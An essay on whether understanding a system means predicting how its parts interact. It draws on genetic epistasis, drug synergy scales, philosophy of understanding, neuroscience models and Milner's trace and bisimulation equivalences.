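# Does understanding a system mean predicting how its parts interact?

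## What does the claim say?

Scientists in many fields study a system one part at a time. Geneticists delete single genes, pharmacologists test single drugs, and neuroscientists silence single groups of cells. They end up with a list of what each part does. According to the claim, people with such a list do not yet understand the system, though they often say they do, because people show that they understand a system by predicting what its parts do together. The claim has no recognised founding text. Versions of it appear in management writing, biology and neuroscience, and the usual wording is loose enough to cover at least three different theses.

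A staircase lamp with one switch downstairs and another upstairs is about the simplest example of why interactions matter. The lamp is off when both switches are down, and flipping either one up by itself turns it on. With both switches up, the lamp is off, although someone who had correctly recorded what each switch does alone would probably expect it to be on.

### Components and interactions

Each switch is a component, a part of a system that someone can describe, change or remove separately. Its isolated behaviour is what it does alone, or what happens when it changes and everything else stays at a fixed baseline (here, both switches down). Its context is everything connected to it during observation. For the downstairs switch, this includes the wiring and the position of the upstairs switch. An interaction is the difference between what components do together and what we would predict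 by combining their separate effects under a stated rule.

The simplest rule is addition. Write f(00) for the output at the baseline, f(10) for the output when only the first component changes, f(01) when only the second changes, and f(11) when both do. The first component's separate effect is f(10) − f(00) and the second's is f(01) − f(00). Add both effects to the baseline and the additive prediction for the pair is f(10) + f(01) − f(00). Subtract that from what actually happens:

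interaction = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

With 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one, the staircase gives these values.

| | Upstairs down | Upstairs up |
|---|---|---|
| Downstairs down | 0 | 1 |
| Downstairs up | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The additive prediction was 2, which is not a state a lamp can be in.

The same formula can be regrouped as [f(11) − f(01)] − [f(10) − f(00)], which is the effect of the first component once the second has changed, minus its effect in isolation. For the switch, that is −1 − 1. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, define epistasis, the geneticists' word for interaction, this way. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the same difference to describe how one input affects a machine-learning model's output, alone and alongside the other inputs. Grouped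 this way, an interaction measures the error in predicting a component's effect in a changed context from its effect in isolation.

The result depends on the baseline. If the staircase starts with the downstairs switch up and the lamp lit, flipping either switch alone turns the lamp off, flipping both leaves it on, and the formula gives +2. A switch's average effect over both positions of the other switch is zero, as though the switch did nothing.

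Proteins can behave like this too. Poelwijk and colleagues analysed measurements on a small protein module that binds a short peptide. One mutation in the module raised the binding energy by 2.05 kilocalories per mole with the normal peptide, which means it weakened binding. When the peptide was also mutated, the same change lowered the energy by 1.71 and so strengthened binding. Averaged over all the backgrounds in the experiment, the effect was 0.23. The statement "this mutation weakens binding" is true of the mutation in isolation but is a poor guide to its effect when other mutations are present.

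### Which rule for combining?

Suppose that each of two drugs alone halves the growth of a bacterial culture, and that both together reduce it to a quarter. If the effects add, the two drugs together should stop growth, since each removes half. With normal growth set at 1, the observed growth exceeds that prediction by 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = +0.25, which is the additive interaction. But someone who expects the second drug to halve whatever growth the first one leaves will multiply, predict 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and find no interaction in the same data.

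Logarithms turn the multiplicative rule into the additive one, as *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* does for yeast growth rates. In base 2, halving is −1 and quartering is −2, so the two drugs' effects add.

Pharmacologists have argued for most of a century over which expectation is right. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, compare the two main candidates. Bliss independence assumes that the drugs act by separate routes, and in the example above it gives the same answer as multiplication. Loewe additivity is based on the idea that a drug combined with itself should never count as interacting. The two rules can give sharply different answers. Suppose the "two drugs" are two portions of one compound, and that one portion halves growth while two portions leave only a tenth of it. Under Loewe's rule, this is just the effect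 of a bigger dose. Under Bliss's rule, the pair should have left a quarter, so the extra reduction counts as synergy.

Tang and colleagues add that the same pair can be synergistic under one model and antagonistic under the other, and that researchers have tended to favour whichever model predicts the smaller combined effect, because this makes synergy easier to find. A 1992 meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, tried to settle the matter but went no further than asking authors to name the model they used.

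Epidemiologists have the same problem, since the same data can show a positive interaction on an additive scale and a negative one on a multiplicative scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example from a study of smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11 per cent with neither exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos only, 0.95 per cent with smoking only and 4.5 per cent with both. The risk with both is about three percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but the risk ratio is only 0.78 times what multiplying them predicts.

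In any data set, the multiplicative prediction minus the additive one equals [f(10) − f(00)] × [f(01) − f(00)] ÷ f(00), which is zero only if one of the two factors has no effect. So whenever both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that to report an interaction on some scale is only to report that both factors have an effect.

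Does that empty the claim? I would be a cheap victory for the sceptic if it did, and it does not.

The joint outcome f(11) is the same under every combining rule. The rule only determines how much of it to credit to the parts and how much to the interaction. A fair test therefore requires a forecast of the joint outcome and compares it with a combining rule fixed beforehand.

Data can also favour one rule over another. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St.Onge and colleagues, 2008) compared four rules for predicting the growth of yeast with two mutated genes. One rule predicts that the double mutant will grow as fast as the slower of the two single mutants. Studies using that rule provided the only evidence for 52 per cent of the synergistic interactions then on record for yeast, but a product rule was better at identifying genes with related functions. The choice of rule made little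 difference when each mutation alone reduced growth by less than a tenth.

In *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim repeated the comparison on a much larger yeast collection. They argue that a good rule should classify most pairs of genes as non-interacting, since two genes picked at random are unlikely to be closely connected. Among pairs whose healthier single mutant grew at 72 per cent of the normal rate, the median error was −0.8 per cent for the product rule, 9.8 per cent for addition and −16.8 per cent for the slower-mutant rule.

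Even so, one rule for combining the effects of gene deletions may not fit a whole experiment. *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk* tracks the level of a stress-response protein in yeast. Deleting one gene added a roughly constant amount to that level in most double mutants, while deleting another multiplied it by about one and a half.

Sometimes the purpose of an analysis determines which scale to use. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 per cent in people with one genotype and from 4 to 10 per cent in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction. But 100 doses would cure three extra people if given to the first group and six if given to the second, a difference that appears only on the additive scale.

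And some interactions survive any choice of scale for the output. Raising the downstairs switch brightens the lamp in one context and darkens it in the other. No rescaling that keeps "on" above "off" can make a rise equal to a fall. (Redescribing the switches, as opposed to rescaling the lamp, is another matter.)

### How much is there to predict?

If each of a system's 20 components can be either changed or left alone, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations in total, including the one in which nothing changes. At one measurement a minute, running continuously, the single changes take 20 minutes, the pairs a little over three hours and all the combinations just under two years. According to Poelwijk and colleagues, a typical protein domain has about 150 positions. Even with only two options at each position, the number of combinations has 46 digits.

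A pairwise interaction is an interaction between two components. These are common in language. *SPEX* (2025), which presents a method for explaining the outputs of large language models, gives the example of "never" and "fails", which express praise together but not separately. Methods that score one word at a time divide the praise between the two words and don't show that it comes from the combination.

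A higher-order interaction involves three or more components and remains after all single and pairwise effects are counted. For three components the formula has eight terms:

f(111) − f(110) − f(101) − f(011) + f(100) + f(010) + f(001) − f(000)

If a vault door opens only when three keys turn together, no single key or pair does anything, and the formula gives an interaction of 1. Someone who tested every key alone and every pair would get six results, all zero, and no hint that the door opens. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that, in general, an absence of pairwise interactions does not rule out higher-order ones.

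The million subsets are an upper limit on the work, and real systems may need far less. The number of steps needed to search every interaction among up to d of n inputs grows like n to the power d, and a thousand inputs already contain some 166 million triples. *SPEX* avoids the full search by relying on the observation that a few interactions often drive a language model's output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler et al., 2025) adds that the larger interactions in such models often come with smaller ones among the same inputs, so a search can start with pairs and build upwards. That strategy fails for systems like the vault door, and only experiments can show how common those are.

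### Three readings

The weakest reading is that knowing how every component behaves in isolation is not enough to understand the system. If this means only that such knowledge does not guarantee understanding, the staircase lamp already proves it and no experiment could overturn it. If it means that such knowledge is never enough, one system whose combined effects follow from its individual effects refutes it. The version worth testing is that, in the systems people actually study, predictions from isolated behaviour and a rule fixed in advance miss by more than measurement error often enough to matter. Accurate predictions across a large collection of combinations, not selected for their oddity, would be evidence against it.

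In the yeast results of Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues, the product rule is almost exactly right for the median pair, but the middle half of the errors is spread over 8 to 10 percentage points. Some of that spread is presumably measurement noise.

A geneticist who multiplies the effects of two single mutations to predict how a yeast double mutant will grow knows more than the list of parts. She also knows that the effects multiply, which people had to measure double mutants to find out. A defender of the claim can fairly count this as knowledge of how parts combine. Granting this concedes little, because one rule that covers millions of pairs is far less to learn than millions of separate interactions, and a system that obeys such a rule is close to what people mean when they say that the parts explain the whole.

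On a stronger reading, nobody understands a system unless they can predict how its parts interact. Taken literally, this is too strict, because it would require a million correct predictions for a system of 20 parts. A more reasonable version covers only the combinations that bear on the question at hand, or a fair sample of combinations. A clear case of someone who understands a system but cannot predict what its parts do together would be evidence against the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires prediction at all.

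According to an article in Physics Magazine, researchers can predict the collective dynamics of some networks without knowing all the interactions in them. This counts against the idea that one must know every interaction to forecast the whole, but it is not a case of understanding without prediction. The article also stresses that mechanisms remain indispensable for predicting how a system responds to an intervention, such as removing or changing a component. The necessity reading therefore holds up fairly well, at least for people who want to alter a system as well as watch it.

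The strongest reading is that anyone who can predict how a system's parts interact understands the system. A counterexample would be a successful predictor that nobody would credit with understanding, such as a table with 1,048,576 rows, filled in by two years of measurement. The table gives the right result for every combination of 20 components but does not explain any of them. If a twenty-first component is added or the wiring changes, the table is useless. A defender can reply that the test should be correct predictions for combinations nobody has measured, which a table cannot give. That is a better test, but a statistical model with no account of the mechanism might still pass it.

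A correct interaction value can also fail to identify the mechanism that produced it. If two switches are wired so that either one can light a lamp, closing them from a start with both open gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the lamp instead needs both switches closed, and the first starts open and the second closed, then closing the first lights the lamp, opening the second leaves it dark, and doing both leaves it dark. This gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. One switch makes the other redundant in the first circuit but disables the other in the second. Oh describes the same ambiguity in machine-learning models, and found in tests on functions with known logic that interaction values alone never distinguished the two situations. A method that also used each input's separate effect and the effect of the remaining inputs identified them about three-quarters of the time.

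Some scientists ask for more than prediction. *My definition of understanding*, a personal note by a researcher on fly brains, requires knowing the function of every component, explaining how the components work together, and correctly predicting what happens after each one is removed. It also requires building another system from scratch that does the same job, a requirement that no table of outcomes could meet.

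## Does understanding require prediction at all?

A person can know the history and routes of the New York subway and still have little idea how it works. *Understanding*, by the philosopher Grimm (2009), uses this example to distinguish knowing a lot about a thing from understanding it. On his account, the person doesn't grasp how the subway's parts relate to and depend on one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with ordinary knowledge, which can be of a single, isolated fact. Anyone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. Understanding even a small event seems to require connecting it to something else, and many philosophers begin from this thought.

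Grimm argues that understanding why something happened takes more mental work than accepting a true sentence with "because" in it. In Grimm's example, a woman in a café knocks her table with her knee and her coffee spills. A friend who was not there hears that the knock caused the spill and believes it, so the friend knows the cause. But the friend could know this and still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all.

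The example is a little artificial, since anyone who has handled a cup could answer both questions. Grimm allows for this and says only that the knowledge and the ability can occur separately. When someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener seems to understand from that one word, but already knows how roads, cars and appointments affect each other. This apparent counterexample therefore hardly shows that a single fact is enough for understanding.

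### Relations between what?

In the 1990s, Jaegwon Kim asked where these relations exist. Explanatory internalists place them among a person's beliefs, or among the sentences that express those beliefs. Kim's main example of an internalist is Carl Hempel, for whom explaining why a metal bar rusted means deriving a sentence about the rust from sentences about the damp air, the bar's composition and a law connecting them. Explanatory externalists place the relations in the world. On their view, a person who understands the rust grasps how it depends on the damp, and the sentences are only a means of grasping this. John Greco makes the same point about a good map of Manhattan, which helps people understand the streets rather than the map itself.

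The difference matters when a person has a coherent story that is false. Grimm puts a visiting shaman in the café, who believes that he spilled the coffee by willing it. He has decent evidence for his powers, because people have always humoured him. His beliefs fit together, and he can even say what he thinks would have happened if he hadn't willed the spill, which is that the cup would have stayed upright. Grimm credits him with subjective understanding and reserves objective understanding for people whose picture is also more or less correct. Internalists such as Jonathan Kvanvig can exclude the shaman too, by requiring that the beliefs be true as well as coherent. Both approaches require checking the story against the world, and prediction is one way to do that. If the shaman wills nothing and somebody else's knee hits a table, he will wrongly expect the coffee to stay in the cup.

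Grimm, Greco and Finnur Dellsén defend versions of the view that people who understand something grasp relations of dependence. Causation is one kind of dependence but perhaps not the only kind. The weight of a wall depends on the weight of its bricks, though it would be odd to say that one causes the other.

Dependence involves possibilities. Saying that the spill depended on the knock means, roughly, that there would have been no spill without the knock, which describes something that did not happen. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding "locates it in a network of possibility".

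A staircase lamp controlled by two switches has four possible settings. Someone who has recorded what each switch does alone knows whether the lamp is on in three of them, but not in the fourth, where both switches have been flipped.

### What if things had been different?

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, turned this idea into a test in 2003. A person who understands why something happened should be able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm's account of "grasping" is close to Woodward's test. He compares grasping to handling a simple lever system. A person moves one lever, sees what else moves, and eventually can anticipate the result without touching anything. A mechanic who understands engines can likewise anticipate how an engine she has never seen will respond to a change.

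Grimm and Woodward make prediction part of understanding, but whether they also require people to predict *interactions* depends on which questions a person must be able to answer. In Grimm's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the person must anticipate how adjusting one variable would affect the others. Predicting the effect of two simultaneous changes requires more than this, because the changes may interact.

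Suppose that, in the café, a gentler knock would not have spilled the coffee, and the actual knock would also have spilled a fuller cup. We could know both of these things without knowing whether a gentler knock would have spilled a fuller cup.

The formula for an interaction shows why. Rearranged, it gives the joint outcome:

f(11) = f(10) + f(01) − f(00) + interaction

Correct answers about each change alone, together with the actual situation, give every term except the last, which could still have any value. The staircase and a lamp that either of two switches can light illustrate this (1 means the lamp is lit).

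| | Both down | Only first up | Only second up | Both up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either-switch lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who starts with both switches down and asks about one switch at a time will get identical answers for the two lamps.

Two changes can be treated as one change followed by another, but the second then starts from a new baseline. A system of 20 components with two states each has 20 × 2¹⁹ single changes across all possible starting states, or about 10.5 million. Someone who knew the effect of every one could also answer questions about pairs, but would then have worked out the whole system.

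The causal diagrams that philosophers and psychologists use to represent dependence can leave out how causes combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces one in which arrows run from two variables, S and Y, to a third, X. The arrows show that X depends on both, but it takes an equation or a table to show how S and Y combine to produce X. So a person might know every arrow in a system and pass a version of Woodward's test that asks about one change at a time, but be unable to predict what happens when two variables change together.

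### Predicting without understanding

Hempel connected understanding with prediction more directly. He held that an explanation helps people understand an event by showing that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected. If that were right, explanation and prediction would have the same form and would differ only in whether the argument came before or after the event.

A barometer is the standard counterexample. When the needle drops, a storm often follows, and a sailor who knows this can derive "there will be a storm" from the reading and the regularity. The derivation has roughly the form Hempel required of an explanation, but the needle does not explain the storm, because both depend on a fall in air pressure. Answering Woodward's questions shows this. If someone had jammed the needle, the storm would still have come, and if someone had pushed the needle down on a fine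 day, the weather would have stayed fine.

The barometer example therefore counts against the strongest reading of the claim, that successful prediction is enough for understanding, only if forecasting from observation is all the prediction required. A defender can also require predictions about what happens when someone changes a component, and the sailor who knows only the regularity has no basis for those.

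Planetary astronomy is a larger example of the same thing. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, points out that astronomers predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years with Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth on combinations of circles. It adds that Newton's replacement barely improved the predictions but covered orbits, falling apples and tides with one law. The essay omits Kepler, whose ellipses had already made the tables of planetary positions much more accurate. It is still right about what the single law added, since Ptolemy's system didn't explain how an apple falls.

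The essay also describes a recent experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, but when they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, the results were nonsense. The implied law of gravity changed depending on which part of the data they examined. The Transmitter concludes that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb and could never help anyone send a rocket to the Moon. The experiment shows only that this further training did not recover a single law, and another method might still find one in the network. But a rocket would be a new component in the solar system, and accurate predictions for familiar orbits were no evidence that the network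 could handle one.

None of these predictors could handle every change, but Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that could. Unlike a table of measured outcomes, the oracle would be right even about combinations nobody had tried, so it would pass any test consisting only of predictions. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, quotes their argument that such an oracle would still not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about.

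A decent reply is that the person consulting the oracle predicts nothing, just as a student with a calculator gets the right products without being good at multiplication. If understanding is an ability of the person, the test should cover what people can work out for themselves. This reply saves part of the strongest reading, but it requires people to reach their predictions in a particular way, so it gives up the idea that correct predictions are enough.

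### Understanding without detailed forecasts

Biologists understand how evolution produces adaptation. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. But biologists cannot predict what the descendants of today's sparrows will look like in five million years, because that depends on future mutations and environments.

Darwin understood a good deal about how species change without having a correct account of the components that carry those changes, which makes him a difficult case for the view that understanding must be built up from the parts. In *Some limitations of reductionism about epistemology*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo recalls asking an audience how likely it was that Darwin's theory was true. Someone said 97 per cent. Ngo pointed out that Darwin knew nothing about genetics, and suggested that there was more like a 97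 per cent chance of the theory being something like 97 per cent true. He was making a point about approximate truth, but the example also bears on understanding.

Three bodies moving under gravity are in one respect a harder case, since nothing about the law is missing. By Newton's law, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force of

G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where G is a constant. With three bodies, the force on each one is the sum of the pulls from the other two, taking their directions into account. There is no extra force that appears only when all three are present. Anyone who has measured the pairs can calculate the forces in the trio exactly.

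Even so, there is no general formula that people can use to say where three bodies will be at a distant time. A computer can follow them in small steps, but in many arrangements tiny errors in the starting positions grow exponentially. Suppose that an error grows tenfold every thousand years. Then a mistake of one millimetre becomes a thousand kilometres after nine thousand years, and every further thousand years of forecast costs another decimal place in the original measurement. Before long, no instrument could be good enough. (Some trios are far better behaved. The Sun, the Earth and the Moon are regular enough for astronomers to predict eclipses centuries ahead.)

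How well the pairs predict the three-body system depends on the quantity being predicted. The forces between pairs perfectly predict the forces in the whole system, but knowing how each pair would move without the third body is almost no help in predicting where the bodies will be after ten thousand years.

If "predicting" means making a detailed forecast, evolution and the three-body problem both count against the claim that understanding a system requires predicting how its parts interact. They don't count against the weaker claim that how parts behave in isolation is often a poor guide to the whole. If anything, gravity supports that claim, since a body on its own travels in a straight line.

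The usual defence of the stricter reading is to ask for a different kind of prediction. De Regt proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. He took the idea from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and Richard Feynman also endorsed it. By this standard, astronomers understand the motion of three bodies rather well. They can predict that the total energy will stay the same, and that a close group of three stars will probably end with one of them, usually the lightest, thrown out and the other two orbiting each other. They can also answer Woodward's kind of question by saying that, without the third star, the other two would have followed simple curves.

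Biologists who study evolution can predict that heavier use of an antibiotic will tend to spread resistance to it, even though they cannot predict which bacterium will mutate on a given day.

I find this reply convincing up to a point, but qualitative predictions are harder to score. "Resistance will tend to spread" allows for many outcomes, and someone free to interpret it afterwards can nearly always claim success. The reply works only if the forecasts rule something out and people write them down before they see the result.

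### How people misjudge their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies suggesting that people often cannot tell whether they understand a system. Participants rated their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and helicopters on a seven-point scale, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth.

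The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts, procedures and the plots of stories, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because any test makes people more modest. It was strongest for things whose workings people can see. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people looking at a device can work out parts of an explanation on the spot, and mistake this for already knowing the explanation.

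Keil later used bicycle pedals as an example. Most people have seen the pedals, chain and back wheel many times and could name them all, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their accounts of how the pedals drive the bicycle forward are often very wrong. This fits the suspicion that people mistake familiarity with parts for knowledge of how they work together. The evidence is indirect, however. Rozenblit and Keil measured how people's confidence changed when they tried to explain something, but did not ask them to predict what would happen if two parts changed at once, as a direct test of the claim would.

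### Gears

Writers in the rationality community, a loose network of bloggers and forum users interested in how to reason well, distinguish models with "gears" from models that only describe a system's outward behaviour.

The term comes from *Gears in understanding*, a post by a writer who goes by Valentine. It begins with an opaque box that has one gear visible on the left and another on the right. Someone turns the left gear anticlockwise, and the reader has to predict which way the right gear will turn. While the box is shut, either answer is possible, so if Joe looks inside and says "clockwise", the reader may as well believe him. Once the box is open, the reader can follow the gears across and see that Joe must be wrong, however many people agree with him, unless the reader has misunderstood the mechanism.

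Valentine offers three tests of whether a model is like the open box. If the model turned out to be wrong, how much else would one learn? How incoherent is it to imagine the model being right but one variable being different? Could someone who forgot one variable work it out from the rest? A child who carries the 1 when adding 25 and 18 because the teacher said to gets the correct answer, but her model of addition fails all three tests. She can easily imagine a world in which carrying is unnecessary, and if she forgot the rule, she could not reconstruct it.

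Gears also illustrate how much someone can predict from a combining rule. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so in a single row the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. Someone who knows this rule does not have to test each row. If three gears each touch the other two, none of them can move, although any two could turn together. This also follows from the rule, because no gear can turn opposite to two neighbours that are turning opposite to each other.

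John Wentworth, who developed Valentine's idea, imagines a competition to predict how a wheel on one side of a gearbox turns when somebody cranks the other side. With hundreds of thousands of measurements, the winning program predicts very well, but it cannot tell a box with three gears from a box with five if they behave alike from outside. According to Wentworth, a model with gears makes predictions about the inside that someone could check by opening the box. It can also predict what one half of the machine will do after somebody hits the other half with a hammer, even without data on hammers. He adds that someone has to verify that the two halves have no hidden connection, so the method depends on getting the interactions right.

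His best example comes from economics. In nearly a century of data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. This seemed to mean that a government could keep unemployment down by letting prices rise. But the pattern broke down after a central bank changed its own behaviour, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had already published models built from the expectations of individual workers and firms, and had predicted that the pattern would break once people came to expect the inflation.

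Valentine distinguishes having gears from being accurate, so a model with gears doesn't necessarily amount to understanding. The shaman in the café could have a model with plenty of gears. Gears let a person reason from known parts to untested combinations, and this is just as easy with a wrong model as with a right one.

Ngo makes a related criticism of reductionism. He objects to philosophers studying knowledge one belief at a time, but not to breaking things down in physics or most of science. For example, the old puzzle of why anyone should expect one billiard ball to bounce off another has no good answer if the bounce is treated as an isolated regularity. But people also believe that the balls consist of atoms that repel each other, and they could not stop expecting the bounce without giving up much of physics. This argument is close to Valentine's second test.

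He says something similar about the brain. He thinks a neuron that responds to someone's grandmother represents her because of its connections to the arms that reach out to hug her and to the areas that produce her name, and that nobody could discover this from the neuron itself. He seems right about why the neuron has its meaning. But neuroscientists found cells that respond to particular people by recording from single neurons while showing patients pictures, so they learned something worth knowing by studying one component in its normal context.

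### Does a better predictor help neuroscientists understand the brain?

Neuroscience now has a real counterpart to the philosophers' oracle, an imagined device that predicts correctly without explaining why. Chirimuuta argues that by using artificial neural networks to predict the activity of real neurons, researchers have gained accuracy but lost understanding.

One of her cases is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that helps control movement. Researchers record neurons there and try to work out which way an animal or a patient intends to move an arm. A method from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the intended movement matches it. The algorithm weights each neuron's preferred direction by how fast the neuron is firing, and the sum is the predicted movement. Anyone can see without a computer that if a "down"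 neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron fires moderately, the arm will go down and slightly to the left.

The method rests on false assumptions, such as that preferred directions are evenly spread across the neurons. Other researchers later trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, to map the recordings directly to movements. Users reached targets faster with it than with a leading conventional method. But the people who built it could not say, even roughly, how it related firing rates to movement.

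Vision research has a similar history, which bears more closely on interactions. Early models treated a neuron as adding up the light in some regions of its visual field and subtracting the light in others. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs and films, which stimulate many neurons with different preferences at once. Later models added simple formulas for how neurons inhibit one another, but these also fell short on natural scenes. Convolutional networks, the type that transformed computer image recognition, did much better. One of them, trained only on retinal responses to films of random flicker, also predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which a table of past measurements could not have done.

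Chirimuuta uses de Regt's criterion to argue that these networks still provide less understanding. A scientist using the old model knows without calculating that more light in the right place means a stronger response. She can't form such an expectation from the trained network, because its equations are implicit in a huge number of connection strengths and, even written out, would be too long and nonlinear to take in. Chirimuuta thinks this problem will last, because the complexity that makes the predictions good also makes the model hard to follow.

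In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that she has confused understanding a model with using a model to understand the brain. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two of them. He understands his model perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model is a weighted sum of five factors, but she always leaves one out and sometimes mixes up the weights. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner conclude that she understands the behaviour better than he does, even though she understands her own model less well.

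I doubt that the example shows much. Counting Alice's more accurate predictions as better understanding assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether one follows from the other. Trained networks are also difficult because they are nothing like her model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor and is simple enough that she can nearly do the sum in her head.

Their real cases are more persuasive. In one, researchers trained networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism for short-term changes in connection strength and some without it. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the mechanism held up better when they lost connections, and their activity was closer to that recorded in the prefrontal cortex of primates. The researchers could learn this by asking what would be different if one component were missing and building networks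 without it, rather than by following every calculation. Crook and Kästner also concede that whether complex models deepen understanding in a given case is an empirical question.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both treat being able to make rough predictions without exact calculation as a mark of understanding. Crook and Kästner also include being able to answer a wide range of questions and to intervene. Neither side describes anyone who understands the brain but can't predict anything about it.

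Chirimuuta credits the simple model of a visual neuron with giving scientists understanding, although it works for dots and bars but fails when many things appear together. She can accept this because she thinks scientists often gain understanding from idealisations that are not literally true. Anyone who claims that understanding is shown by predicting interactions has to accept the uncomfortable result that the scientists understood less than they thought.

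## Can two parts behave alike on their own and differently in combination?

Two components can behave identically in isolation and then differ when each is put into the same context, though a lot depends on what counts as identical behavior. Neuroscientists need experiments to find out whether a description of a neuron still holds in new surroundings. For machines and programs that follow exact rules, people can sometimes prove whether a description will still hold.

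### Two drinks machines

The standard example comes from Robin Milner, a British computer scientist who developed a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side. *Trace Equivalence* (Noll and Thiemann, 2025) presents it as a pair of drinks machines.

Machine A takes a coin and then offers both tea and coffee. The customer presses a button, gets the drink, and can insert another coin. Machine B also takes a coin and dispenses one drink, but it selects the drink as the coin drops. Sometimes only the tea button works afterwards, and sometimes only the coffee button. In Milner's notation, a dot means "and then" and a plus sign marks a choice:

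A = coin.(tea.A + coffee.A)

B = coin.tea.B + coin.coffee.B

A trace is any sequence of events that a machine can produce from its starting state, such as "coin, tea, coin, coffee, coin". Two machines are trace equivalent if they have exactly the same traces. These two machines are trace equivalent because in both, coins and drinks alternate, and either drink may follow any coin.

A customer who drinks only tea can keep buying it from machine A forever. With machine B, she may pay and find that only the coffee button works. She won't take coffee, and the machine won't accept another coin until somebody does, so nothing more can happen. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. If machine B selected each drink with equal probability, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten teas in a row.

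Traces still correctly predict the possible logs of a combination. A machine and a customer can go through a sequence together only if each could go through it separately, so the tea drinker produces the same possible logs with either machine: coin, tea, coin, tea, and so on, stopping at any point. Noll and Thiemann prove that replacing a process with a trace-equivalent one leaves the traces of any combination in Milner's notation unchanged. But a log that ends with a coin does not show whether the observer stopped watching or the customer got stuck.

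### What makes a replacement safe?

Recording only complete runs, which end because nothing more can happen, does not solve the problem, as Noll and Thiemann show. Suppose each machine serves one drink and then shuts down for good. Both have the same two complete runs, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee". If we tape over the tea button on each, machine A still always reaches "coin, coffee", but machine B can also stop after "coin", if it has selected tea. The machines had identical complete runs in isolation, but different ones after the same change to their surroundings.

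An engineer who replaces a part with a cheaper equivalent needs the equivalence to hold wherever the part might be used. Mathematicians call an equivalence with this property a congruence. For example, 7 and 12 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. If we add 4 to each, or multiply each by 3, the results all leave a remainder of 1. The remainders match whatever whole number we add or multiply by, so 7 can stand in for 12 in those calculations if we only need the remainder. But it can't always stand in for 12 as an exponent, since 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 3, while 2¹² is 4,096, which leaves 1.

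Milner wanted an equivalence that would separate the two drinks machines, and used one called bisimulation, which compares what processes can do at every stage. You can picture it as a game. A challenger makes a move on either machine, and a defender has to make the same move on the other. They continue from wherever the machines end up, and the challenger can switch machines at any time. The machines are bisimilar if the defender can always reply.

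Here the challenger wins in two moves. She puts a coin into machine B, which selects coffee, and the defender puts a coin into machine A. The challenger then takes tea from machine A, and the defender cannot take tea from machine B.

A bisimulation is a list of pairs of states. For each pair (p, q) on the list, if p can do an action and become p′, then q must be able to do the same action and become some q′ such that (p′, q′) is also on the list. The same must hold with p and q exchanged. Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation includes the pair of their starting states.

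Bisimulation can also draw distinctions that no customer would notice. Suppose a machine C sometimes selects tea, sometimes selects coffee and sometimes leaves both buttons working. The challenger can beat a defender who has only machine B by putting a coin into machine C on an occasion when it leaves both buttons working. Machine B has to select one drink, and the challenger then asks for the other. Yet with either machine, a customer can get stuck by insisting on one particular drink, but not if they will accept both.

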